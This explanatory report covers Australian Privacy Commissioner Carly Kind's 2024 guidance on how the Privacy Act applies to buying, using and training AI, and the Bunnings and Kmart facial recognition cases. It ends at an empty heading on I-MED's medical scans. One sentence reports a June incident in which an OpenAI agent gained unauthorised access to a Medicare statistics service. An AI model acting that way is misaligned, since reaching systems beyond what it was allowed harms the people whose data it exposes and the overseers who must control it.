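# Carly Kind as Australian Privacy Commissioner: guidance on privacy and AI

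## The Privacy Commissioner's role and the law behind the AI guidance

Australia's Privacy Commissioner oversees how federal agencies and most larger businesses handle personal information. Carly Kind, a human rights lawyer, has held the post since 26 February 2024. Her term runs for five years, according to *Carly Kind*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Before her appointment, she had been the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how data and AI affect society, since 2019. In October 2024, her office published two guides on how the Privacy Act 1988 applies to artificial intelligence. The guides give the regulator's view of what the Act already requires of organisations that buy a chatbot or train their own model, and they did not change the law.

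Kind is one of three commissioners at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), an independent federal agency that regulates privacy and freedom of information, the public's right to see government documents. She is responsible only for privacy, and another commissioner handles freedom of information. The third, the Information Commissioner, heads the agency and, according to the Attorney-General's Department, sets its strategic direction and is accountable for its performance and corporate functions. Elizabeth Tydd has held that post since 16 August 2024. The posts had overlapped for years, and Kind's predecessor, Angelene Falk, was Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner at the same time. When the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, announced Kind's appointment in November 2023, he noted in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*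 that the OAIC would have three separate commissioners for the first time since 2015.

### Whom and what the Privacy Act covers

Until 10 December 2026, when a duty to disclose certain decisions made with computer programs begins, nothing in the Act's main principles singles out AI. The law firm behind Gilbert + Tobin's *OAIC AI guidance* calls the Act principles-based and technology neutral. The same duties apply whether a clerk works through paper files or a language model summarises them. Those duties are the 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), and many of them turn on general phrases such as "reasonable steps" and "fair means", so somebody has to work out what they require in each new setting. Seven of the principles matter most for AI:

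- APP 1 requires an organisation to manage personal information openly, which includes publishing a clear privacy policy.
- APP 3 lets it collect only the personal information that it reasonably needs for its functions, by lawful and fair means, and generally requires consent if the information is sensitive.
- APP 5 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell people that it is collecting their information, and why.
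- APP 6 confines it to the purpose for which it collected the information, unless the person consents to another use or an exception applies.
- APP 8 requires it, before disclosing personal information to someone overseas, to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient respects the APPs.
- APP 10 requires reasonable steps to keep the information accurate, up to date and complete.
- APP 11 requires reasonable steps to protect the information from misuse, loss and intrusion, and to destroy or de-identify it when the organisation no longer needs it.

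The Act binds federal government agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, and some smaller ones, such as private health clinics. Lawyers call these "APP entities". A small business below the threshold can paste its customers' details into a public chatbot without breaching the APPs, unless a special rule brings it under the Act. The Act also exempts much of what private employers do with their own staff's records. The government's 2026 draft of further privacy reforms would leave both exemptions unchanged, according to *A new era for privacy in Australia*, an analysis by the law firm Sparke Helmore.

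The Act also covers conduct outside Australia by any organisation with an "Australian link", which a company has if, for example, it carries on business in Australia. Under the OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* (2024), whether an AI developer does so depends on whether the transactions that make up or support its business occur in Australia. A company whose business is providing digital platform services to Australians will generally meet this test, even if it trained its model overseas. In October 2026 the OAIC (2026) opened an investigation into the privacy practices of Shenzhen Qingcheng Future Technology, which makes the phone app for HeyCyan smart glasses. Enforcing the result of an investigation against a company with no staff or assets in Australia could be much harder than opening one.

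All of these duties apply to "personal information", which means information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. A phone number or a recognisable photograph will usually qualify, and so will a record without a name if someone could reasonably link it with other information to identify the person. The information or opinion need not be true. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for a real, named councillor, the false claim is personal information about her, as is a deepfake video of her taking a bribe.

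The OAIC goes further in its companion guide for users of AI, *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* (2024), which treats generating or inferring personal information with an AI system as collecting it, so APP 3 applies. On this reading, a retailer whose software infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant has collected information about her, even though neither she nor anyone else disclosed it. The retailer then has to show that it reasonably needed the information.

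"Sensitive information" is a protected subset of personal information that covers health, race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and some biometric data, among other categories. An organisation generally needs consent to collect it. In both guides, the OAIC counts photographs and videos as sensitive information if someone could infer a person's race or health from them, so a large share of ordinary pictures of people may qualify. Anyone who gathers images in bulk to train a model may therefore need consent from the people in them.

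### What weight the guidance carries

OAIC guidance is not legally binding. Departing from it is not in itself a breach of the Privacy Act, and a court that hears a privacy case decides for itself what the Act means. Stephanie Otorepec, an OAIC director, introduced the developer guide in a blog post on the day of its release, writing that it "interprets the Australian Privacy Act as it currently stands".

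The guides matter in practice because the office that wrote them also handles complaints and runs investigations. The iTnews article *OAIC draws lines on data usage for generative AI training* described them as showing how the regulator intends to adjudicate. An organisation that departs from the OAIC's reading of the law may be right, but it will probably have to argue its case.

A determination has much more force. It is the commissioner's formal decision on whether an organisation interfered with someone's privacy. She can direct the organisation to stop, put matters right or pay compensation, and the organisation can ask a tribunal to review the decision. A civil penalty order is more serious still, and only a court can make one, after the regulator has brought a case and proved it. Infringement and compliance notices now fall between the two. The OAIC (2026) issued its first such notices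 on 3 December 2026, under powers that Parliament added in 2024. *Beyond compliance*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllison, describes how an investigation can escalate through these notices into penalty proceedings.

The verbs in the guides help distinguish legal requirements from advice. In the developer guide, the OAIC promises to present best practice as a "recommendation or suggestion" wherever the law does not clearly require it. For example, the OAIC is restating APP 10 when it writes that organisations *must* take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. It only *recommends* keeping personal information out of public chatbots, and ignoring that advice does not by itself break the law.

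Much of the guidance falls between stating the law and recommending good practice. For example, it says developers who doubt whether the Act applies to them "should err on the side of caution" and assume that it does, to avoid regulatory risk. This is hardly a statement of law, since the Act either applies or it doesn't, but it is more pointed than a tip about good practice. References to regulatory risk are best read as signs that the OAIC thinks an organisation's legal argument could fail on that point.

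The draft reforms of 2026 show that such readings can be provisional. According to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform*, the amended definition of "collects" would recognise that an organisation can obtain personal information by generating it with AI. That would put the OAIC's view of inference into the statute. But the draft seems to depart from the OAIC's view on photographs. An organisation would not collect sensitive information merely by holding material from which someone could derive it. It would collect the information when it first recorded or used it *as* sensitive, or at the outset if that was always the purpose. In the department's example, a caterer that takes a halal meal order would not collect sensitive information until it used the order to infer the customer's religion and sent marketing about a festival. This approach would probably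 narrow the guides' position on images, though not for a developer who set out to infer race or health from faces.

The proposed changes are not yet law. The department took submissions from 31 August to 18 September 2026, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia’s Privacy Act reforms* noted that the bill had not reached Parliament and might change or go no further. For now, the guides describe the Act as the regulator understands it.

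### How the guides came about

The OAIC's first guidance on privacy compliance in AI was part of a joint paper. The OAIC belongs to the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, along with Australia's regulators for competition, communications and online safety. The forum published a working paper on large language models in 2023 and another in September 2024 on multimodal foundation models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. The OAIC used the second paper to set out how the Privacy Act applies, according to *OAIC’s Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The OAIC published its two full guides the next month, on 21 October 2024.

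One guide is for deployers, meaning anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. Internal use counts, so a firm that only transcribes its own meetings with AI is a deployer. The other is for developers of generative AI, including companies that fine-tune somebody else's finished model (adjust it by further training on a small, specialised dataset). Many organisations will therefore need both. Neither guide is complete. The developer guide, for example, covers APPs 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10, and the OAIC acknowledges that it omits other relevant APPs, including APP 8 on overseas disclosure and APP 11 on security.

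Kind gave her reasons for the guides in the OAIC's media release. Businesses were asking what good AI governance looks like, and Australians were increasingly worried about the use of their personal information, above all to train generative AI. She said the guides "should remove any doubt about how Australia's existing privacy law applies to AI", which was too hopeful. They make clear that the Act applies to AI, including to training and to information that a model makes up. But the OAIC says that whether a developer may use personal information to build a model depends on how the developer collected it, for what purpose, and whether any of it is sensitive.

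Kind also warned that the OAIC expected organisations to be cautious, assess risks and treat privacy as a key consideration, and that it reserved the right to act against those that did not. In the same release, she argued that the Act should be changed to include a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. The guides do not rely on this proposed duty.

Otorepec lists work by the British, French and Canadian privacy regulators that the OAIC looked at while drafting, and says the office aligned its guidance with theirs where it could, to make things easier for companies that operate in several countries. It could not align the guidance on every point. The Australian Act has no "legitimate interests" basis, which in European law lets an organisation process personal data without consent if its interests outweigh the effect on the individual. A developer that relies on this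 basis in Europe needs a different one in Australia.

### The safety standard and the guardrails

Both guides refer readers to a companion document, the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which the government has since retired. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the standard on 5 September 2024, setting out ten "guardrails" for organisations that build or use AI. Exactly a year after the OAIC released its guides, the department published a shorter successor, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, with six practices instead of ten guardrails. A later department notice states that the standard is no longer in use and that the National AI Centre's Essential AI Practices have replaced it. The guides' passages on the standard are therefore out of date, but this matters little because the standard never created legal obligations.

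In September 2024 the government also proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, in a paper that the OAIC cites in its deployer guide. It abandoned them in the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, choosing instead to rely on existing legal frameworks, "ensuring that established laws remain the foundation" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* Privacy law is among the existing laws that must now regulate AI, as the summary for business leaders in MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains. The OAIC had written its guides expecting AI-specific rules to supplement them, but for most organisations those rules never arrived.

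Binding rules returned to the agenda within a year, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation on 10 November 2026 for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models, and a regulator to enforce it. The companies would have to accept independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government was responding to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, Lexie White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The new duties would fall on the makers of frontier models, whereas the abandoned guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses of AI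 across the economy. A bank or hospital using a frontier model would therefore still have to look to the Privacy Act for its obligations to the people whose information it enters.

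## How to choose and use a commercial AI product under the guidance

A bank or hospital buying an AI tool can start with the guide for deployers to learn what the Privacy Act expects. The first questions, before choosing a product, are whether the job needs AI and whether it needs personal information. The OAIC says organisations should not use AI products simply because they are available. This advice has some legal basis. If an organisation could do the work without having AI generate personal information, generating it may fail APP 3's test of reasonable need.

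### Checking the product before buying it

If the job does need AI, the buyer has to find out what data the developer used to train the product, because poor or irrelevant training data can cause the buyer to breach its accuracy duty under APP 10. The OAIC gives the example of a medical algorithm trained on Swiss patients, which may perform badly in Australia, where patients and treatments differ. A hospital can press the maker of a specialised diagnostic tool for this information. Developers of large language models seldom describe their training data in detail, so the buyer of a general-purpose chatbot will probably learn less and have to rely more on its own tests. It should run these tests before launch, especially if customers will use the chatbot.

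The guide suggests searching for past security incidents and asking how the developer blocks attacks, including prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data. Running the product on the organisation's own premises limits outsiders' access, while using a cloud service raises the questions of where the servers are and whether information will leave Australia.

A buyer can check the contract and the settings to see who else will see the data. Some products let the owner train the AI on whatever customers type, so one customer's details could appear in an answer to another. Others send parts of a prompt to a search engine. A buyer can switch such features off or bar staff from entering personal information, but the OAIC says a ban needs to be supported by training and audits.

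A privacy impact assessment brings these checks together in one document. The guide says only that organisations "should" do one. Gordon and Burrett of MinterEllison, in *OAIC clarifies artificial intelligence (AI) privacy obligations* (2024), advise completing it before anyone uses the tool. A later case suggests that skipping it can be unlawful. According to the OAIC, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, held in February 2026 that the hardware chain Bunnings should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment of its facial recognition system, and that the lack of one contributed to a breach of APP 1. A company that skips the assessment for a risky product is therefore taking a legal risk, though a grammar tool hardly needs the same treatment.

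### What staff may put in

Typing personal information into an AI system is a "use" if the information stays within the organisation's control, and a "disclosure" if the organisation makes it accessible to outsiders and gives up effective control of it. APP 6 governs both, so the organisation must rely on the original purpose of collection, consent or another exception.

The OAIC gives the example of an insurance company whose staff paste a customer's claim, including health details, into a public chatbot and ask for a report on whether to accept it. Doing so discloses the information to the chatbot's owner. The insurer might argue that it collected the information to assess the claim and disclosed it for the same purpose. The OAIC does not rule this argument out, but it interprets ambiguous purposes narrowly and considers what the insurer told the customer when it collected the information.

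If assessing a claim does not include disclosing it to an AI company, the insurer needs an exception to disclose it. Without consent, it would probably rely on the reasonable expectations exception, which for health information also requires the new purpose to be directly related to the original one. The OAIC thinks this exception may be hard to establish if the insurer never told customers about such disclosures, given public concern about chatbots. It does not say that such a disclosure would be a breach, but an insurer whose notices never mentioned AI companies would have a weak case. If the chatbot's owner is overseas, APP 8 also applies.

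If the staff instead enter the same claim and ask for the same report in a closed, proprietary system that keeps the information inside the company, this is a use, because nobody outside receives the information. The purpose is also much easier to defend, because the OAIC distinguishes AI that merely helps with the original purpose from purposes that are about AI itself, such as training a model. Assessing a claim with an in-house tool helps with the original purpose, so the insurer probably needs no fresh consent under APP 6. The OAIC reaches a similar result for a company that collected customer data for tailored marketing and then analyses it with a proprietary system. Fine-tuning the model on those customers' records would be a new purpose that needs its own justification.

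Many commercial products fall between the two, such as a cloud service whose owner promises not to train on customers' data. If the developer can access the personal information the system processes, the OAIC treats this as a disclosure, which the organisation should mention in its collection notice. An "enterprise" subscription doesn't necessarily rule out such access, so the buyer has to read the terms. Even where APP 6 allows the use, the OAIC expects staff to enter only as much personal information as the task requires. For example, a claims assessor can often leave out the customer's name.

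Some lawyers drop the "best practice" label from the advice against entering personal information into public AI tools. Corrs' *The crossroads of AI and privacy compliance* says such information "should not be entered", while Gordon and Burrett keep the label. The difference matters to a business whose customer has agreed to let it draft a letter with a free chatbot, since consent satisfies APP 6. But "best practice" is too mild for the insurer's staff, whose actions may have been unlawful anyway. The advice makes most sense as a workplace rule, since few employees could apply APP 6 to each prompt.

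### What comes out

The OAIC treats what an AI system generates about a person as collected because it reads the Act's broad definition of collection to include creating information from information an organisation already holds. This reading makes sense because, if the rules covered only what people hand over, a company that needed consent to ask customers about their politics could instead work out their views from their social media posts.

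APP 3 also requires the organisation, besides needing the information, to generate it by lawful and fair means. Inferring things about people without their knowledge will usually be unfair. The organisation must also show that asking the person directly would be unreasonable or impracticable. This is hard to show for a bank that deals with the same customer every month, and the cost of asking counts only if the burden is excessive. Sensitive information generally requires consent as well. If APP 3 did not permit the collection, the organisation must destroy or de-identify the information it generated.

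This scheme is hard to apply to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), because organisations don't set out to collect them and have no reasonable need for a made-up allegation about a real person. In practice the rule means checking for such errors and deleting them. A model can also produce true personal information that the user didn't ask for. The OAIC describes a workplace safety company that asked a chatbot for fictional scenarios for a course at an Australian prison. One of them was a real case involving a former employee of that prison, with full names and details from court proceedings that were still under way. Deepfakes also raise the problem of consent, since a generated image of a real person can contain sensitive biometric information even when the scene is false.

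However, an organisation "collects" personal information only if it does so for inclusion in a record or a generally available publication, as Kind noted in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025). A false answer that appears on a screen and is not saved might therefore not count as collection. But a saved chat history is a record, so organisations will seldom be able to rely on this limit.

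APP 10 requires stronger steps to keep such information accurate when it is more sensitive or when a mistake could do more harm. The OAIC suggests marking an output as a probabilistic assessment, recording which system and data produced it, and giving a person responsibility for checking it and the power to overturn it. An output may not need to be perfectly accurate if the risk is low and everyone treats it as a guess. The OAIC warns that even all these measures may not be enough for decisions that affect someone's legal rights.

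An employer that screens job applications with AI should first ask whether it needs to, given the known risk of bias. If it goes ahead, it must have controls. The OAIC lists a review of how the developer trained the product, human oversight, trained staff and periodic checks of the output. A manager who sees only the shortlist cannot notice good candidates the software rejected, so the checks would have to include rejected applications, which the guide does not spell out.

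### Meeting minutes and the problem of consent

An organisation that transcribes its meetings with AI collects whatever anyone says about an identifiable person. It has to destroy or de-identify what it does not reasonably need, such as a private conversation that the system happened to record. It needs consent to collect sensitive information, and because nobody knows in advance what will come up, the OAIC recommends seeking consent as best practice. The OAIC says this could mean telling attendees that the system is on and letting them object at the outset.

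Elsewhere in the same guide, the OAIC says that an organisation cannot infer consent merely because it gave people notice. This is only just consistent with accepting the meeting method, which differs from notice alone in giving people a chance to object. The OAIC accepts the method only if the message is so prominent that attendees have probably read it, and if the consequences of failing to opt out are not serious. A routine project meeting may meet these conditions, but a disciplinary meeting probably would not. It is also doubtful whether a junior employee who would have to object in front of her manager has much of a choice.

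The method also doesn't help people who are absent. If two colleagues discuss a client's cancer, the client has not consented, and APP 3 generally requires her consent.

### Telling people, and watching the product afterwards

Organisations should describe their use of AI in their privacy policies and collection notices, and make sure customers know when they are dealing with a chatbot. From 10 December 2026, a separate duty requires privacy policies to describe certain automated decisions.

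The guide is less clear about explaining a decision to the person it affects. The OAIC says in one passage that organisations "must ensure" they can explain AI outputs, including decisions, but in another it describes giving the client a meaningful explanation as best practice. The stricter reading is safer for a home loan or an insurance claim, because the OAIC says that a system whose behaviour an organisation cannot understand or clearly explain may be unsuitable for such decisions.

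Organisations need to keep managing an AI product after they buy it. The OAIC gives the hypothetical example of Zelda, an assistant that summarises customer interactions in the tone of a friendly colleague. Staff like Zelda, but its training data goes out of date, and it makes more and more errors while people continue to trust it. The remedies are written rules on permitted uses, regular audits and staff who know what the tool gets wrong.

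### Bunnings and Kmart

The law firms' notes explain the guide more than they criticise it. Retailers have raised the serious objections, in two cases where Kind applied the same principles on collection, necessity and notice to facial recognition.

Bunnings used the technology in 63 stores across Victoria and New South Wales for three years from November 2018, according to the OAIC's factsheet *Bunnings determination*. Cameras captured everyone who walked in, probably hundreds of thousands of people, and software compared their faces with those of people Bunnings had identified as a risk, for example because of past crime or violence. According to MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*, Bunnings argued that it never collected customers' information because it held it for only about four milliseconds. It also relied on exceptions that allow an organisation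 to collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent a serious threat to safety or to act against unlawful activity.

In November 2024 Kind published a determination against Bunnings over its use of facial recognition. She said in the OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* that shoppers would not have known about the system and that the company had failed to put proper practices and procedures in place. According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she also found the scanning disproportionate, while acknowledging that it could reduce violence and theft. Bunnings asked the tribunal to review the decision. Its managing director, Mike Schneider, said the company had hoped Kind would accept that it had balanced privacy against the need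 to protect staff and customers (Bunnings, 2024).

On 4 February 2026, the tribunal upheld Kind's findings that Bunnings had breached APP 1 and APP 5 through poor governance and inadequate notice, and agreed with her that even momentary capture is collection. It also accepted the factors she had used to judge necessity: whether the technology was suitable and effective, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether its use was proportionate. But it applied them differently and overturned her finding that Bunnings needed consent. Kind explained in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that the tribunal had pointed to serious violence by repeat offenders, the size and layout of the stores, and the axes and drills on their shelves. The tribunal also gave weight to the company's data security and the small amount of data it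 kept. Kind did not appeal, but she told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

Kmart's case is harder for a retailer to defend, because the company used facial recognition mainly against refund fraud. Between June 2020 and July 2022, 28 stores took five or six images of each person at the entrance and again at the returns counter. The software turned the best image into a numerical description of the face. At the counter, it compared this with the faces of people who had entered that store and with a list of suspected fraudsters. In her August 2025 determination, Kind found that Kmart had not obtained consent and that consent could not be implied from its signs. She also found that Kmart had failed to notify customers properly and had left required information out of its privacy policies.

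The main dispute was whether the system was necessary. Kind accepted that Kmart had reason to suspect fraud and that the manager behind the trial sincerely believed in the system, but that belief also had to be reasonable. To be necessary, the system had to be more than helpful or convenient, though it didn't have to be indispensable. It could catch only some kinds of refund fraud. Kmart argued that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective. Kind rejected that test and suggested moving the returns counter to the entrance, tagging goods electronically or tightening the refund policy. She later wrote in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society* that scanning everyone to catch a small proportion of customers was disproportionate. Her orders required Kmart to apologise, publish an account of what it had done and eventually destroy the data, but not to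 pay anything.

Kmart replied that it had kept images only of people it suspected or knew to have committed refund fraud. It also said threatening incidents over refunds had risen by 85 per cent between August 2024 and March 2025, SBS's *Unlawful* reported. On 1 August 2024, Kmart had begun requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns, which was close to one of the alternatives Kind proposed. The rise suggests that a measure that better protects customers' privacy can expose the staff who enforce it to more threats, although the stricter policy may not have caused the rise. Kmart's case is still before the tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026).

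Retailers have long asked for more certainty about facial recognition. Kind wrote in her post on the Kmart decision that the Act neither bans the technology nor approves it in general, and that she will judge each use on its facts. That is probably right as law, but retailers must still guess whether their own use complies, and a wrong guess could be expensive. The industry has a substantial case for acting. The Australian Retail Council says 10 per cent of offenders commit about 60 per cent of retail crime, and that 81 per cent of people in its poll would support using the technology to identify someone who had threatened staff with a weapon, as Kelly reported in *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail* (2026). In the OAIC's survey, the share of Australians who rank facial recognition among their biggest privacy risks rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026. The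 two results are compatible, since people may want an armed offender identified and still dislike being scanned themselves.

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would bring the technology back, starting in South Australia in February 2027 and reaching the other states and territories during the year. It says that if a person does not match its watchlist, it will delete their data within two seconds. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected that the system treats every customer as a suspect (Information Age, *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia*, 2026). The OAIC told Information Age that it had played no part in "endorsing or approving" the plan.

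### The regulator's own use of AI

The OAIC has started using AI itself. In February 2025, its *Our AI transparency statement* (2025) said it used no AI for any regulatory, operational or administrative function. The statement of 22 October 2026 lists uses in human resources, finance, communications and public engagement. AI may also support case management, for example by summarising information or searching for particular details in a dataset. The OAIC says it does not use AI to make statutory or administrative decisions.

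The office now has a chief AI officer, a register of approved uses and compulsory staff training in AI ethics. But in its new statement it still promises to follow the retired Voluntary AI Safety Standard. It also dropped an earlier promise to assess risks thoroughly if it adopted AI, according to *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a site that follows such statements. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish supporting a decision from making one. If an officer relies on an AI summary of a complaint, the summary is newly collected personal information on the OAIC's own reading, and someone has to check it against the file.

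## How to judge whether personal information may train a generative AI model

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' emails is a developer, so it needs the OAIC's other guide as well. Whether it may use the emails depends largely on how it got them. Developers scrape data from the web, get datasets from others or reuse information they already hold, and different rules apply to each. In every case, the developer has to establish what the model is for and what the data contains.

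### Purpose and minimisation

The OAIC wants developers to define a current purpose for the model and not to collect information for an undefined future product. Without a purpose, nobody can judge what information the developer reasonably needs. In the OAIC's example, a model that drafts preliminary reports on brain scans will probably need scans and the matching medical reports, but the developer should consider removing details that identify the patients. The test is much less useful for a general-purpose model, whose developer can claim to need almost any text. The OAIC accepts that such a developer may be unable to assess every privacy risk at the start, and suggests that the developer update its privacy impact assessment as it learns more.

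The developer then has to check the dataset for personal information, including in captions, labels and metadata. If it finds any, it should consider whether it could train the model with less or none. It can exclude public social media profiles from its crawl, limit collection to certain dates, and filter out personal details before training. Research that the OAIC cites suggests filters work for well-defined items such as government identifiers but may miss a message that reveals something sensitive in ordinary words.

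### Scraping the web

A public post about an identifiable person is still personal information, so a developer that copies it has to comply with APP 3. Someone else may have posted it, and even a person who posted it herself may not have expected a company to train a model on it.

APP 3 requires the developer to collect information directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable, which a company crawling millions of pages could probably show. It must also use lawful and fair means. Covert collection is generally unfair, and the OAIC considers scraping generally covert, because the people concerned seldom know about it. Whether this makes a particular scrape unfair depends on circumstances such as:

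- what the person would reasonably expect;
- how sensitive the information is;
- the purpose of the collection, including how the model is meant to work;
- the risk of harm to individuals;
- whether the person whom the information is about intentionally made it public;
- what the developer will do to protect privacy, such as deleting or de-identifying information or giving people control over its use.

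The OAIC does not rank these six circumstances. Most of them would support training a model on engineers' signed technical articles, but would weigh against training one on posts from a support forum for people with gambling debts.

Earlier cases give only partial guidance. Court Data Australia copied court lists into a database that anyone could search by name. The OAIC found this unfair because people on the lists did not know about the copying and could not have expected it, and because the copying breached the court portal's conditions of use. The tribunal affirmed the decision in May 2025, according to OAIC briefing notes from that November. Scraping a site against its terms is therefore risky. In 2024 Kind also found against two property businesses, DG Institute and Property Lovers, which had scraped court lists and death notices to find people who might have to sell their homes. But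 the tribunal did not uphold the OAIC's finding that Clearview AI had unfairly scraped faces for a facial recognition tool, according to DLA Piper's *What is data scraping?* (2025). It did uphold the finding that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent. A developer could argue that its own scraping is fairer than that of Court Data and the property businesses, because they used scraped data to single out named people, which is seldom the aim of training a language model.

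A developer cannot rely on that argument for sensitive information, which it must not collect without consent unless an exception applies. In the OAIC's example, a developer that scrapes public profile pictures clear enough to recognise people and infer their race or a medical condition needs their consent. It cannot infer consent from the website's failure to block scrapers, and the person who uploaded a picture may not be the person in it. If the developer has no consent and no exception applies, it must delete the pictures. Deletion limits the harm but probably does not make the original collection lawful.

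The OAIC is less clear about how many photographs count as sensitive information. One passage includes any photograph from which someone can infer race or health, while another says information may be sensitive if it "clearly implies" these things. An ordinary portrait might meet only the first, looser test.

APP 5 also requires scrapers to take reasonable steps to notify people. If they cannot contact individuals, the OAIC suggests a public notice describing the categories of personal information and the kinds of websites scraped, with domain names and URLs if possible. It recommends leaving a reasonable time between the notice and the training.

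### Using someone else's dataset

Obtaining a dataset from a data broker or university generally counts as collecting the personal information in it, so the developer has to ask how the supplier got it. The supplier may have told people that it would pass their information on for AI training, which helps make the developer's collection fair. It may also have obtained consent on the developer's behalf. The OAIC recommends asking for the sources of the data, copies of the notices people received, and a contractual promise that supplying the data for training complies with the Privacy Act. A supplier that isn't bound by the Act should promise that the supply would comply if the Act applied.

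Nobody can negotiate such a promise for Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A developer using an open dataset has to study what the publisher says about where and how the data was collected, then weigh the same risks as if it had scraped the pages itself. Before training, it may need to delete sensitive information and delete or de-identify the remaining personal information. Some datasets contain only links, and a developer that downloads the linked pages is scraping them.

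### Reusing information already held

A developer that already holds the information needs to satisfy APP 6. If it collected the information to run a social media service, that is the primary purpose, even if it had other plans at the time. It needs consent or an exception to use the information to train a model for another purpose. Consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and come from someone able to understand and communicate it. Agreeing to a general privacy policy is not enough.

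A developer without consent will usually turn to the reasonable expectations exception, which has two requirements. A reasonable, properly informed person in the individual's position would have to expect the use, and the use must have more than a tenuous link to the primary purpose. For sensitive information, the use must be closely associated with that purpose. The OAIC doubts that a developer can easily show this connection if it collected the information to provide a service and now wants to train a model to sell outside that service.

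The OAIC gives particular weight to people's expectations at the time of collection, because that is when the organisation sets its primary purpose. It asks whether the organisation's notice or privacy policy at that time mentioned training generative AI, and whether the new use was a well-understood internal business practice. A vague reference to "research" is not enough. Later notices can matter because expectations change, but an updated policy or new notice will generally not justify using previously collected information by itself.

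In the OAIC's main example, a social media company has collected posts since 2010. In 2024 it changes its privacy policy and uses all of them to train a language model that it plans to license to others. This breaches APP 6 if the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and users would not have expected it. A month before the guide appeared, a Meta representative confirmed to an Australian senator that the company had taken public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, according to TechRadar's *Meta admits it scraped all Australian Facebook posts since 2007*. Meta could argue that a model built into its own apps is closer to the original service than one licensed to others, but it would still have to show that someone posting in 2010 would have expected the use.

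A chatbot company can much more easily justify retraining its model on users' conversations if a sentence above the box where they type says that it does this, and its privacy policy explains it in more detail. The OAIC thinks retraining would then probably be within users' expectations and related to providing the chatbot. It does not discuss a user who types in a diagnosis, in which case retraining would have to be directly related to providing the chatbot.

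### Consent, an opt-out or both

The OAIC gives inconsistent advice to developers that cannot clearly meet the reasonable expectations test. In its top five takeaways, its main discussion of compliance and a separate checklist, *Privacy considerations when developing or training generative AI models*, it advises them to seek consent "and/or" offer an opt-out. In its quick reference guide and practical tips, it advises them to seek consent "and" offer an opt-out.

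The wording matters for people who never reply. Suppose a bank writes to former customers about training a model on their old queries. If an opt-out is enough, the bank can use the records of everyone who ignores the letter. If it also needs express consent, it can use only the records of those who agree.

Requiring consent fits the Act better, because APP 6 has no exception for offering an opt-out and the OAIC says developers should generally not treat a failure to object as consent. Yet in the OAIC's own example, a bank wants to give customer queries to a developer to fine-tune a chatbot and cannot de-identify them. The bank tells current and former customers about the plan, lets them opt out, updates its privacy policy and collection notice, and agrees on filters to keep personal information out of the chatbot's answers. The OAIC presents these steps as complying with APP 6 without mentioning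 express consent.

The OAIC may mean that a prominent notice, an easy opt-out and enough time to use it can support implied consent or shape reasonable expectations. Read, Evans and colleagues (2025) say in the MinterEllison note *OAIC privacy guidance for AI developers* that developers who can show neither consent nor reasonable expectations must offer an opt-out. This leaves open whether the opt-out makes the use lawful. Express consent is the safer choice, particularly for health information.

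### De-identification and accuracy

A developer can avoid much of this by de-identifying information so that it is no longer about anyone reasonably identifiable. But the OAIC treats de-identification as a secondary use, so the developer needs a basis for it under APP 6. If it collects identifiable records, it must comply with APP 3 even if it plans to remove the names later. Whether the data is de-identified also depends on who receives it, since an outsider may be able to match it with other records. When the guide came out, Otorepec warned that re-identification was getting easier and that "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, was not yet a robust solution.

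APP 10 requires developers to take reasonable steps to make personal information accurate, both in the training data and in what they later use or disclose. The OAIC expects less from the developer of a model that writes songs than from the developer of one that summarises insurance claims for assessors. Possible steps include checking the training data, testing for biased or false output, stating when the data ends, and having a way to update the system. A developer that intends its model's output only as guesses has to tell users so. Disclaimers are of limited use for a general-purpose model, because the developer can't ensure that users will treat the model's answers as guesses.

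### I-MED's medical scans

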